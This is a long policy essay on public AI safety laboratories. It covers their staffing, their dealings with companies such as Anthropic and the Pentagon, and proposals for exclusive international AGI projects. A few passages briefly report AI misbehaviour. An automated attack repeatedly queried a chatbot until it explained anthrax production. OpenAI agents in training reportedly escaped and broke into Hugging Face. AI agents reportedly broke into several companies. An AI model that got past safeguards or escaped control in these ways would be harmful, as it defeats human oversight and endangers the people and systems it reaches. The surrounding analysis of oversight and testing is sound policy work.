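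Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving AISI after about two years. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says he is returning to the San Francisco area for family reasons, calls AISI his favourite job so far, and says he plans to start a non-profit for alignment research. AISI also changed directors during the year. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May, but Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors in November. In September, Leung became vice-chair and also an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These few senior moves don't show how much turnover there is among ordinary researchers, but each one affects an institution this small.

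### What can make up for lower pay

Of the things that might draw researchers to a public project, a sense of mission has the best evidence. Some people accepted pay cuts to join AISI, and some researchers have left companies over safety. One left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). An OpenAI safety leader resigned the following month, saying that AI companies were not nearly cautious enough, according to IT之家. A public laboratory could try to recruit such people. However, AISI's staff include only those who accepted, and nobody has counted how many refused because of the salary. Companies also appeal to mission, and Anthropic can offer a worried researcher a safety job with very high pay.

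Freedom to choose a research topic also helps with recruitment. Irving argues that companies pursue a fairly narrow range of safety strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers can try others. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside companies, which have better access to frontier models, but he now calls that a "bad take". He still thinks that work requiring full-scale training or complete access to the newest models is easier inside a company. A safety laboratory can therefore make a more convincing offer to someone with an unusual idea than to someone who wants to work on the biggest model.

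Ample compute is valuable to researchers who would otherwise work at a university. The safety laboratory's 10,000 chips would give each of its 150 researchers an average of 67 chips running all year, worth about $1.5 million at the rental price used earlier. Few universities could match that. AISI offers priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion and early access to companies' models. But Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might stop providing early access.

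An international organisation could offer tax-free salaries. CERN staff and EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries, although the EU taxes its officials itself. At British rates for 2025–26, someone earning £145,000 takes home about £88,600. If that salary were tax-free, it would be worth as much as a taxed salary of about £251,000, which is well above AISI's pay but only about a ninth of OpenAI's London average.

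Secondments avoid the salary problem if the company keeps paying its employee. They work well for borrowing an engineer for six months to set up a cluster of chips, but poorly for staffing a team that tests the same company's models.

These benefits probably appeal most to people early in their careers. Xander Davies, who was 25 when *The Star* profiled AISI, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco and leads a team that attacks AI models' safeguards. Irving thinks few places are better than AISI for a younger researcher who wants to combine a public mission with advanced technical work. A laboratory could pay competitive salaries to a dozen senior people and fill its other positions with young researchers, but it would have to accept that many of them will leave once they are skilled enough to work at OpenAI.

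### Clearance, secrecy and conflicts of interest

Security rules exclude some of the few people who can do the work. AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality, but the Chief Research Officer advert lists the groups who normally qualify, and Americans are not among them. Davies is American, so exceptions happen, but they can delay a start. DSIT's research unit requires a higher level of clearance, for which candidates normally need five years' residence in Britain, and staff need an even higher level once in the job. A multinational project would face the same problem in each member country unless members accepted each other's checks. The delay would be justified for staff who handle a frontier model's weights, but less so for those who work only on published models, so the project should set the level of clearance by job.

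Secrecy also takes away one attraction of public research, the chance to publish. Miles Brundage cited constraints on publishing when he resigned from OpenAI, according to the newsletter Memorandum. AISI promises its researchers opportunities to publish, but *The Star* reports that it keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with selected agencies and companies. According to Seifert, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, a founder of CERN, turned down a professorship in Chicago in 1946 because the secrecy there shocked him. He then campaigned for a European laboratory, partly to stop talented colleagues from leaving for America. An AI laboratory could tell recruits which of its teams may publish before they sign.

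Relocation affects everyone with a family, and Irving's departure shows that a good job may not be enough to keep a researcher. The Centre for Future Generations says that European AI projects have lacked concentrated talent, among other things. Its plan to leave most open research with outside teams would spare many recruits a move, but people in different cities would have fewer of the useful chance conversations that happen in a shared laboratory.

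People who come from a company, or hope to join one, have a reason to judge it favorably. Ian Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic after joining AISI, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Without dilution by later investors, $50,000 of shares would have grown to about $11 million. No laboratory should let someone with such a holding decide whether Anthropic's next model is dangerous. But if a laboratory makes every recruit sell their shares, some of the best candidates will stay away.

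Future jobs are harder to regulate. Britain already makes senior civil servants apply for approval of some jobs they take after leaving, through a process run by the Civil Service Commission. Suppose an AISI researcher on £145,000 had to wait six months before joining a company. Paying their salary for that time would cost taxpayers £72,500, but at OpenAI's average pay the researcher would lose more than £1 million. Many candidates would refuse a job on those terms. A narrower rule could require staff to disclose job talks with any company and immediately stop working on its models.

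### AI systems in place of staff

AI systems can write code and run experiments, so a laboratory may need fewer people than these estimates suggest. AISI already automates part of its testing. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, four AISI experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it did. The *Misuse Red Team* advert is for people to build attacks that language models carry out. People still choose what to attack and judge whether the answers are dangerous.

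How much labour this saves depends on the work that remains. Suppose *N* people do a job, AI can speed up a fraction *f* of it, and that part then needs only 1/*k* as much human time. The staff required would be

*N* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

With *N* = 300, *f* = 0.6 and *k* = 5, the laboratory would need 156 people. It would still need 120 if AI did its share with no human time. At the $500,000 per person assumed earlier, going from 300 people to 156 would save $72 million a year, minus the cost of the AI systems. The remaining staff would probably be the most expensive, because research judgement would become the bottleneck.

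This also does not close the gap with companies, which can run the same systems on more chips. And a laboratory with hundreds of AI agents needs people to watch them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents still in training escaped and broke into the website Hugging Face, according to IT之家.

The laboratory may also have to buy the best AI systems from the companies it is supposed to check or replace. Sending unpublished tests to a company's model might show the company how the next examination will work. The supplier could raise its prices or end the contract. A model might also overlook faults that it shares with a newer model from the same developer. The laboratory could avoid these problems by running an open model on its own chips, though it would get weaker help. A reasonable compromise would be to buy the best agents for routine programming and published research, and to run open models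 on its own chips for secret tests and anything involving another developer's weights.

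## Working alongside commercial developers

A laboratory that buys AI agents from a company and also tests that company's models depends on it for both tools and access. Any complementary project will have ties like these, because it leaves companies free to build AI and they will continue to make most of the best models. A company can supply the project, share its costs, let it study unreleased models, or use the safety methods it develops. Some companies will do all four, so a dispute over one agreement can easily spread to the other agreements.

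| The company's role | What it gives | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Chips, cloud computing or models | Payment, and expert users whose problems help improve the product |
| Partner | Money, skilled staff or equipment | Scientific data, public facilities and a share in the results |
| Subject of study | Early access to models and information about how it made them | Expert tests, usually free, and some public credibility |
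| User of safety methods | The work of fitting a method to its own models | Research it did not have to pay for |

### Companies as suppliers

A supplier's power over the project depends on what it hands over. The project is safer in a dispute if it owns its chips instead of renting them, and if it runs the model on its own machines instead of reaching it through an API. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at three national laboratories. The agreement gave the scientists a strong model inside a secure site and gave OpenAI unusually demanding users. OpenAI can't switch off a model that runs on the government's own machine, but the laboratories still need OpenAI for the next version.

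### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-known dispute between a state and its AI supplier began with a similar arrangement. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms for military users barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

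In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had not written the existing surveillance laws with AI in mind. The government held that a supplier should have no say in lawful military decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to the news site MeriTalk. Thayer (2026) also defends the Pentagon's position, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders can't plan around a vital system if its vendor reserves control over how they may use it.

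In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was too risky to use, even though the second implied that the Pentagon needed it. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

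Court cases over the two designations had opposite results. On 27 August the Californian court set one designation aside. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had applied the law's definition of a risk too broadly. It also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without bad intentions, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term,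 not because of the company's views on regulation. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deliberate subversion and deceit. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the judges disagreed about the government's motives. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed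 rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

The most useful part of the case for a public AI project is an argument about updates. Anthropic pointed out that it had no back door or remote switch in the Pentagon's copy. The appeals court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A user who holds a copy is protected from a sudden shutdown but can still lose access to the next version, and the field moves so fast that the old one soon falls behind.

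Anthropic depended on the government too, though little of its revenue came directly from the Pentagon. The Pentagon paid it at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of its sales at the early 2026 rate. But the Pentagon also barred its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The government has other power over AI companies too. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet the government still wanted the technology, and in August, with both cases undecided, it was discussing using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, for sensitive work.

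A small state, or a laboratory like EFAI, would have much less to bargain with. It should agree with the developer on permitted uses before its staff come to rely on a model, and secure the right to keep running the current version for a year or two if the two sides have a dispute. A second supplier or a weaker model of its own would also help, since a company can demand less from a customer that could manage without it.

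### Companies as partners

CERN, the example for many public AI plans, turned to a company when it wanted a large AI model. On 15 October 2026, CERN and the French developer Mistral signed a statement of intent to build a "Large Physics Model". A chain of specialised programs now turns the signals from CERN's detectors into a record of the particles that came out of each collision. The planned model would learn to do this whole process from billions of simulated collisions. It could also flag unexpected signals and help physicists compare designs for new detectors. CERN's physicists have good reason to want better tools, because CERN expects the number of collisions to grow tenfold after it upgrades its collider around 2030.

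CERN brings the physics, the data and large-scale computing, and Mistral brings experience training large models. CERN would get a model that physicists everywhere can share, and Mistral would get practice with a kind of data that few of its competitors have handled. Mistral's spokesman for the project runs its AI work for engineering, a likely market for what the company learns.

So far this is only an intention. The partners have disclosed no budget or timeline, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026). Their announcement also leaves open who will own the weights and whether Mistral may sell products based on them. Ho and colleagues suggest a rule for a safety project in this position, based partly on CERN's practice. The project would publish anything that matters for safety, and its member states would own other valuable inventions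 together or license them cheaply. A partner company might want exclusive rights to those inventions, so the members should settle who gets the rights before the research begins.

A model limited to particle collisions raises few safety concerns. Partners in a general-purpose model would have more to disagree about, because the company would usually want to release it sooner than its public partner would. The same conflict can arise over shared computers like the one planned at Argonne. If a safety experiment needs most of the chips for a month while a company has a product to finish, who gets them will depend on who has priority under the contract.

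Chatham House worries that technology companies, with their greater resources and expertise, could capture a public laboratory. It thinks CERN's structure offers some protection, since a company would have to win over many governments at once. EFAI will need such protection more than CERN does because sponsors provide most of its early cash.

### Companies as subjects of study

A testing agreement is demanding for a company, which has to let outsiders look for faults in an unreleased product. In return, the company gets help it could not easily buy. Government testers may know secret details of weapons or foreign hacking methods, and customers may trust their verdict more than the company's own. A public body can also compare rival companies' models better than any single developer could.

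Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access to models by voluntary agreement. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US had reviewed them, so that American systems would be secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), citing Politico. Kelly noted that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. The administration dropped its request within about two and a half weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the *Telegraph*.

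The interruption was short, but it came from a government that was not a party to the agreements, and Britain had no legal right to the models. The EU is in a stronger position, at least legally, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Chatham House contrasts voluntary access with the aerospace industry, where companies must by law share safety information.

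The American institute, now called CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department and supposedly independent, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A company suing the government might reasonably hesitate to show its unreleased models to testers who answer to the president's staff, while one on good terms with the president might hope for a gentle report. Outsiders would struggle to check for either kind of bias because much of the process is secret. The White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but it had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

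A public project should therefore ask for firmer terms than either institute has. It needs a minimum testing period before each release, and access to versions of the model without the usual safeguards, because a thief or a skilled attacker might get past them. For some faults, it will also need to see the training data. Most of all, it needs permission to publish its results. A tester who depends on a company's goodwill for access to the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, and the public can't correct for that if the results stay private. Computer security offers a workable compromise. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

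### How safety methods reach products

Companies already use some methods that public laboratories helped to develop. In August 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons, announced software that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. The agency and its laboratories contributed knowledge that companies should not have, and Anthropic began running the software on conversations with Claude. In preliminary tests it correctly distinguished dangerous conversations from harmless ones 96% of the time.

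Anthropic lost almost no sales by adopting the nuclear filter, because hardly any paying customers want to build a bomb. In the earlier notation, a company's gain *b* from adopting a measure must exceed the measure's cost *c* plus the lost sales *s*. For the filter, *c* was small and *s* was close to zero. A method like this can spread among companies with no help beyond a clear description.

Expensive methods are different. Take the earlier invented example as yearly amounts, with *b* = $70 million, *c* = $100 million and *s* = $200 million. Suppose that a public project does the research and publishes it, which lowers *c* to $40 million. A company that adopted the method alone would still lose

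$40 million + $200 million − $70 million = $170 million.

**Open publication** saves companies the cost of the research, and **free licences** save them fees and lawsuits. Both can matter a great deal when people already want the product. In 1993, soon after the University of Minnesota announced charges for a rival system, Gopher, CERN put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain, and developers moved to the Web. The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and some AI companies use it. But neither route reduces *s*. Volvo let every carmaker use its three-point seat belt from 1959, yet few American cars had shoulder belts until a federal rule required them in 1968.

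**Procurement rules** can make up the loss if the government buys only from companies that use the method. In the example, a company would need at least $170 million a year in extra profit, which at a 40% profit margin means $425 million in extra sales. That is more than four times the yearly value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. Several governments could reach this sum by buying together, but they would have to want the same thing, and public buyers do not always want more caution. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts to loosen companies' limits.

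**Legal requirements** remove *s* by binding every competitor. With the research already done, each company would then gain $30 million a year from the method. But a company that secretly skipped it could still win $200 million of sales from the others, and would come out $170 million ahead. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to exceed

$170 million ÷ 0.25 = $680 million.

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or about $1.5 billion for a company with OpenAI's sales. A fine of that size would be enough in this example, if the Commission were willing to impose it.

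The US relies mainly on voluntary commitments. In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with a White House task force to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Someone still has to design the tests they will use, and a public project would be a better choice than the companies under audit.

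Officials can only write a method into law if they can describe it and defend its cost. A project that had used the method on a large model of its own could tell them how it works and what it costs, and companies would find it harder to argue that the rule was impossible to follow.

### Would public research speed up the race?

Safety research can make models more capable, as training on human ratings did, and a public project's discoveries might too. The project would also train engineers who later joined companies.

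For a safety laboratory the effect would probably be small, because its budget of $400 million a year would equal about 0.05% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are investing in 2026. A single idea can still matter far more than it cost, so the laboratory needs a rule about what to publish. If a paper would bring a dangerous ability forward by one month and the protection against it by four, publishing it would leave people better prepared by three months. If the numbers were reversed, the laboratory should share the result only with testers who need it. Nobody can estimate such figures precisely, but it isn't hard to tell a test for bioweapons knowledge from a cheaper way to train large models. Ho and colleagues' idea of licensing valuable inventions to member states fits badly with this rule, because some of those inventions would speed up the members' own AI companies.

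The objection is harder to answer for a complementary project near the frontier. Companies would face another strong competitor, and other governments might see a reason to start their own projects. The project's supporters can reply that the race is already so intense that one more entrant would change little. This may be true, but it weakens their claim that the project would change how the others behave. Removing the competition would require a merger or a ban, and a complementary project by definition involves neither.

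### Would it replace private safety work?

Free public testing gives companies an excuse to do less of their own. If they cut their spending by 60 cents for every public dollar, a $400 million public laboratory would add only $160 million of safety work. The net benefit might be even smaller, because the people laid off would be those who knew the models best.

Evidence from other research is mixed on whether public funding replaces private spending. The economists David, Hall and Toole reviewed studies of this question in 2000, and about a third found that it did. The effect probably depends largely on what work a public laboratory chooses. Companies have little reason to compare their rivals' models or to fund theory that may have no commercial use for ten years, so a public laboratory would displace little by doing either. Testing can increase private spending, since a company has to pay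 its own engineers to fix the faults that outsiders find.

The December commitments call for each company to have an internal team as well as an external auditor, and a public project could make both a condition of its free tests. It could also require companies to report each year how many people and how much compute they devote to safety. If those numbers fell after the public testing began, the project could start charging for the tests.

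## Replacing commercial developers with a single project

An exclusive project would not have to bargain with commercial developers over access or release dates, because they would have stopped training frontier models or joined the project. With no rivals to take its customers, it could spend as long on safety as its members allowed. Published plans for such a project differ on who would control it and what would happen to the companies. Most would also require governments to stop everyone else from building the same thing.

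### One laboratory under a worldwide cap

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the strictest plan, in which a single, highly secure laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Every member state would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP on its territory and require cloud companies to refuse them. Members would also stop selling AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that did not join or broke the rules.

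The laboratory would first try to rebuild models about as capable as GPT-4, then the best available, in a form that researchers can prove safe. If that worked, it would slowly move on to more capable models. If it failed, the laboratory would stop building and wait for new ideas. Its scientists would work on computers cut off from the internet, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking secrets. They would also sign clauses barring them from similar work elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host country such as Singapore.

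Any state could join, though only a few carefully selected people would take part in the most sensitive research. Members would share the benefits fairly. At first these would be scientific results, such as new medicines found with AI built for one narrow task, and later the profits from general-purpose systems. The plan has no voting rule and no terms for the companies whose main business it would shut down, and it deliberately does not address political feasibility. So a state deciding whether to join would not know how much say it would have over the research, most of which it could not see.

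The cap is also out of date. In *Taking control*, a text addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) keeps it at 10²⁴ FLOP, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT. Apertus, the Swiss public model that came out well over a year behind the frontier, took more than six times as much compute to train. Governments that adopted the cap today would outlaw some of their own projects. Miotti adds a lower threshold, above which companies would have to show that a model was safe before training it. He also wants an emergency switch that would let regulators halt training runs and withdraw models from use, and regular drills to check that it works.

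### Security, safety, capability, distribution

Brundage proposes moving to a single leading project in steps. Companies and countries would first work together on chips and data centres secure enough to protect a model's weights from the most capable spies. Next they would pool their safety research. Companies would attack each other's models to find faults, and agree on one policy for when it was safe to build something more capable. Only then would they combine their chips and trade secrets to take AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would share the results by providing remote access to the strongest models and copies of weaker ones. Brundage puts security first because thieves would otherwise quickly get whatever the members had built.

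In his preferred version, the US would lead. The other countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would join early, as would Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are important to the chip industry. He hopes every country would eventually take part. Riskier decisions would need agreement from more members, though he gives no formula for votes. Randomly chosen people might make some decisions instead, because a country with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the shared one.

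Companies would also join gradually. One might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its commitment to 3%. They could sign promises that take effect only when enough others have signed. Brundage thinks a well-designed process would never require anyone to take a major risk all at once.

A simple calculation shows how far the companies would have to go. If *n* companies of equal size each contribute a share *x* of their compute, the project has *nx* and each company keeps 1 − *x*. The project has more compute than any one of its members once

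*x* > 1 ÷ (*n* + 1).

For four companies, that is only 20%. But Brundage wants the project to be far enough ahead to take its time over safety. If that requires ten times as much compute as any member has left, each of the four would have to contribute 71% of its compute. By then the companies would have more or less merged, and starting gradually does not make the decision to merge much easier.

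Competing with the project could be illegal, depending on how many countries had joined and what they had agreed. Brundage does not expect the project to replace private companies entirely. He calls how they would make money from it a key question, but deliberately leaves it as "an exercise to the reader". The project might give a technology away, let the companies that developed it sell it, or let anyone sell it, and companies would probably want to know which before they contributed their first 1%.

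### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed plan, by the research group Forethought, would adapt the early Intelsat agreement. Forethought prefers this model to CERN or the Manhattan Project because it expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have mainly commercial uses. The project would have nine founders: the Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany.

The US would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be set aside for all countries that followed the rules, including those that did not join. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have none. The US could therefore make most decisions alone. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the central idea as giving other countries real influence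 over a small number of decisions, including which company to hire, what rules the AI must follow, and when to release a model or its weights.

Such decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The main text of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, but the draft treaty at the end leaves this condition out. The omission could give the US complete control. Suppose that only shares belonging to countries count towards the total, and that the founders are the only members so far. The US would then have

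52 ÷ (52 + 15) ≈ 78%

of the votes. Even if the 10% reserve also carried votes, the US would have 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The other founders should insist on putting the missing condition back.

They would also have two technical protections. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock them. Another edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, admits in its notes that the US might reject the switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

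The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, but would own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members could allow training above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project only with its approval, and only for models that could not do much to automate AI research. A company might still be able to train a large model for medicine. But much of AI research is programming, and programming tools are among AI companies' most successful products. A limit strict enough to prevent automated AI research could also rule out those tools.

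Countries that did not join would be in "good standing" if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members. They could buy access to released models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

The plan would divide half of the 10% reserve equally among countries and half by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, China's share would be about $10 billion, or roughly 0.05% of its national income. Tuvalu would get about $270 million, or about $27,000 per person. The profits would give a very small state a good reason to follow the rules, but a large one would care much more about chips and models.

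The plan's author has become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment. Forethought does not currently plan to continue this research.

### An American project

*The Project*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is mainly a forecast. He expected the US government to take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, once officials saw what it could do. The leading laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). They might form a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

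The government would command the project. Aschenbrenner suggests having the Senate confirm the most important officials, but he proposes no voting rule for joining allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own attempts at superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. In return, the US would promise not to use its superintelligence offensively against them. Companies would develop civilian products after the most dangerous period, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

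He argues mainly that start-ups can't protect their models from Chinese spies and that regulators would be too slow if the situation changed every week. He is not confident that a government would do well either. Some of his forecast has held up, including his prediction that AI would bring in over $100 billion a year by about 2026. The laboratories have not merged, but in 2026 the White House controlled who could use new models, a step in the direction he expected.

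The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar but much less detailed proposal in November 2024. The first of its 32 recommendations called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The program would not necessarily be exclusive, since Congress could follow the recommendation by paying several companies without banning anything. Because the program's stated purpose is to win a race, its managers would also find it harder to justify a delay for safety.

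| Plan | Members | Votes | Companies | Limits on outsiders | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all states | No rule given | No terms given | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; chip controls | Shared fairly among members |
| Brundage's plan | US-led at first, eventually all countries | No formula; wider consent for riskier decisions | Join in steps; rights to sell left open | Might or might not be illegal to compete | Remote access and weaker models worldwide |
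| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others may join, including China | 52% for the US; two-thirds for major decisions | Contractors and shareholders without votes | No unapproved training above 10²⁷ FLOP, or loss of AI trade | Profits by share, with 10% for countries in good standing |
| The Project | US and allies | US government in command | Merge and work as contractors | Give up superintelligence in return for benefits | Peaceful uses shared; private products later |
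| US-China Commission | US | Left to the government | Contractors | None | Not covered |

### Why companies might accept

A government could buy the companies. Anthropic alone was worth almost $900 billion in May 2026, which is nearly four years of spending at Apollo's peak rate, and a buyer would also inherit its compute commitments. If the US government first banned the companies from training new frontier models, it could buy them for much less, but investors would sue. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and the courts would have to decide whether the ban counted as a taking.

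Paying in shares would need less cash. Suppose that the project in Forethought's plan gave the whole 23% to the owners of Anthropic and one rival of the same value, in exchange for both companies. The owners would break even if the project was worth

$1.8 trillion ÷ 0.23 ≈ $7.8 trillion.

An investor who expected the project to have a monopoly on AGI might find its shares cheap, but they would carry no votes, and the members could delay a profitable model for years. Investors would pay less for the shares the more they believed the project's promise to be careful.

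Managers might prefer contracts with the project, which would let them keep their companies and give their researchers more compute than they could otherwise afford. But OpenAI and Google would lose their frontier business if the project hired only Anthropic, which would give them strong reason to lobby against the plan. If the project hired all three, they would compete for the next contract and might promise faster results to win it.

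Brundage points out that companies might also join to avoid being nationalised or regulated out of existence. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urges the American left to nationalise AI companies and would give their owners "$20 and bus fare". R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against nationalisation. While politicians disagree this much, a company could reasonably wait to see whether the threat is real.

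Some company leaders might welcome an agreement that stopped everyone at once, as Hassabis suggested in Davos. Even they would need permission to cooperate, because competition law restricts agreements and mergers between rivals and, as far as Brundage knows, has no exception for safety. Joining an exclusive project might also mean giving up their businesses, which they would keep under a pause.

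If persuasion failed, Congress could require a licence to train frontier models and grant one only to the project. Such a law would be a clearer basis for a takeover than the Defense Production Act, which mainly lets the government put its own orders first. The government could then take a company's computers and model weights, but it couldn't force the researchers to come to work. Many would be rich enough to retire, so even a compulsory merger would need their cooperation.

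### Why governments might accept

The US would have to share control of a technology in which it leads, but Forethought argues that it would gain money, a secure supply of chips, and researchers who might refuse to work on a purely American project. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Under its plan, the US would pay $520 billion of that and the other eight founders $150 billion between them. If those eight split the $150 billion equally, each would owe about $19 billion, roughly 7% of New Zealand's yearly national income. The plan does not assign anyone the $100 billion cost of the shares reserved for countries in good standing.

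Allies could threaten the US as well. They might refuse to supply chip-making machines, stop their citizens from working on American AI or close their markets to it. Forethought concedes that such threats are far from anything likely now, but expects them to become more credible if governments come to believe that AI will soon improve itself at enormous speed. The same belief could make American leaders less willing to share the technology. The author thinks they are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. In that case, saving money would be a larger part of the argument, and the project itself would be less likely.

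For the allies, the alternative may be an American project in which they have no say. But joining would not guarantee them access. Aschenbrenner's model for a close alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to work together on the atomic bomb. Three years later Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Forethought's switches and divided weights are meant to guard against a partner being cut off in this way.

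Belfield relies more on chips to get states to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation, while the US and its allies would carry out the frontier training runs. In an earlier project, which received $15,000 from the Future of Life Institute, he planned to combine such an agency with a single facility for all frontier training. Threatening to cut off chips works against countries that import them, but less well against a country that can make its own.

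That country is most likely to be China. MAGIC would need China from an early stage because its cap applies to the whole world. Brundage would start without China but thinks the question of its involvement must be addressed soon, since China is strong in AI and Taiwan makes many of the chips. Forethought assumes the US would not accept China as a founder, so it proposes inviting China later and leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Even if China bought the entire 23%, it could not block a major decision alone. It would give up its own frontier models to become a minority shareholder in a project its main rival controlled.

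China could instead stay outside the project and continue developing AI itself. An American-led project would then be the only developer within its member countries, but it would still be racing China. It might have a longer lead than any single company has today, because it would combine the chips and researchers of several countries. Brundage thinks it would also learn from everyone else's published research while keeping some of its own discoveries secret.

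### Open global investment

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an "open global investment" model, which would keep commercial developers but let people and governments all over the world buy voting shares in them. The companies would develop AGI within rules set by their government. There could be several companies, as now, or only one.

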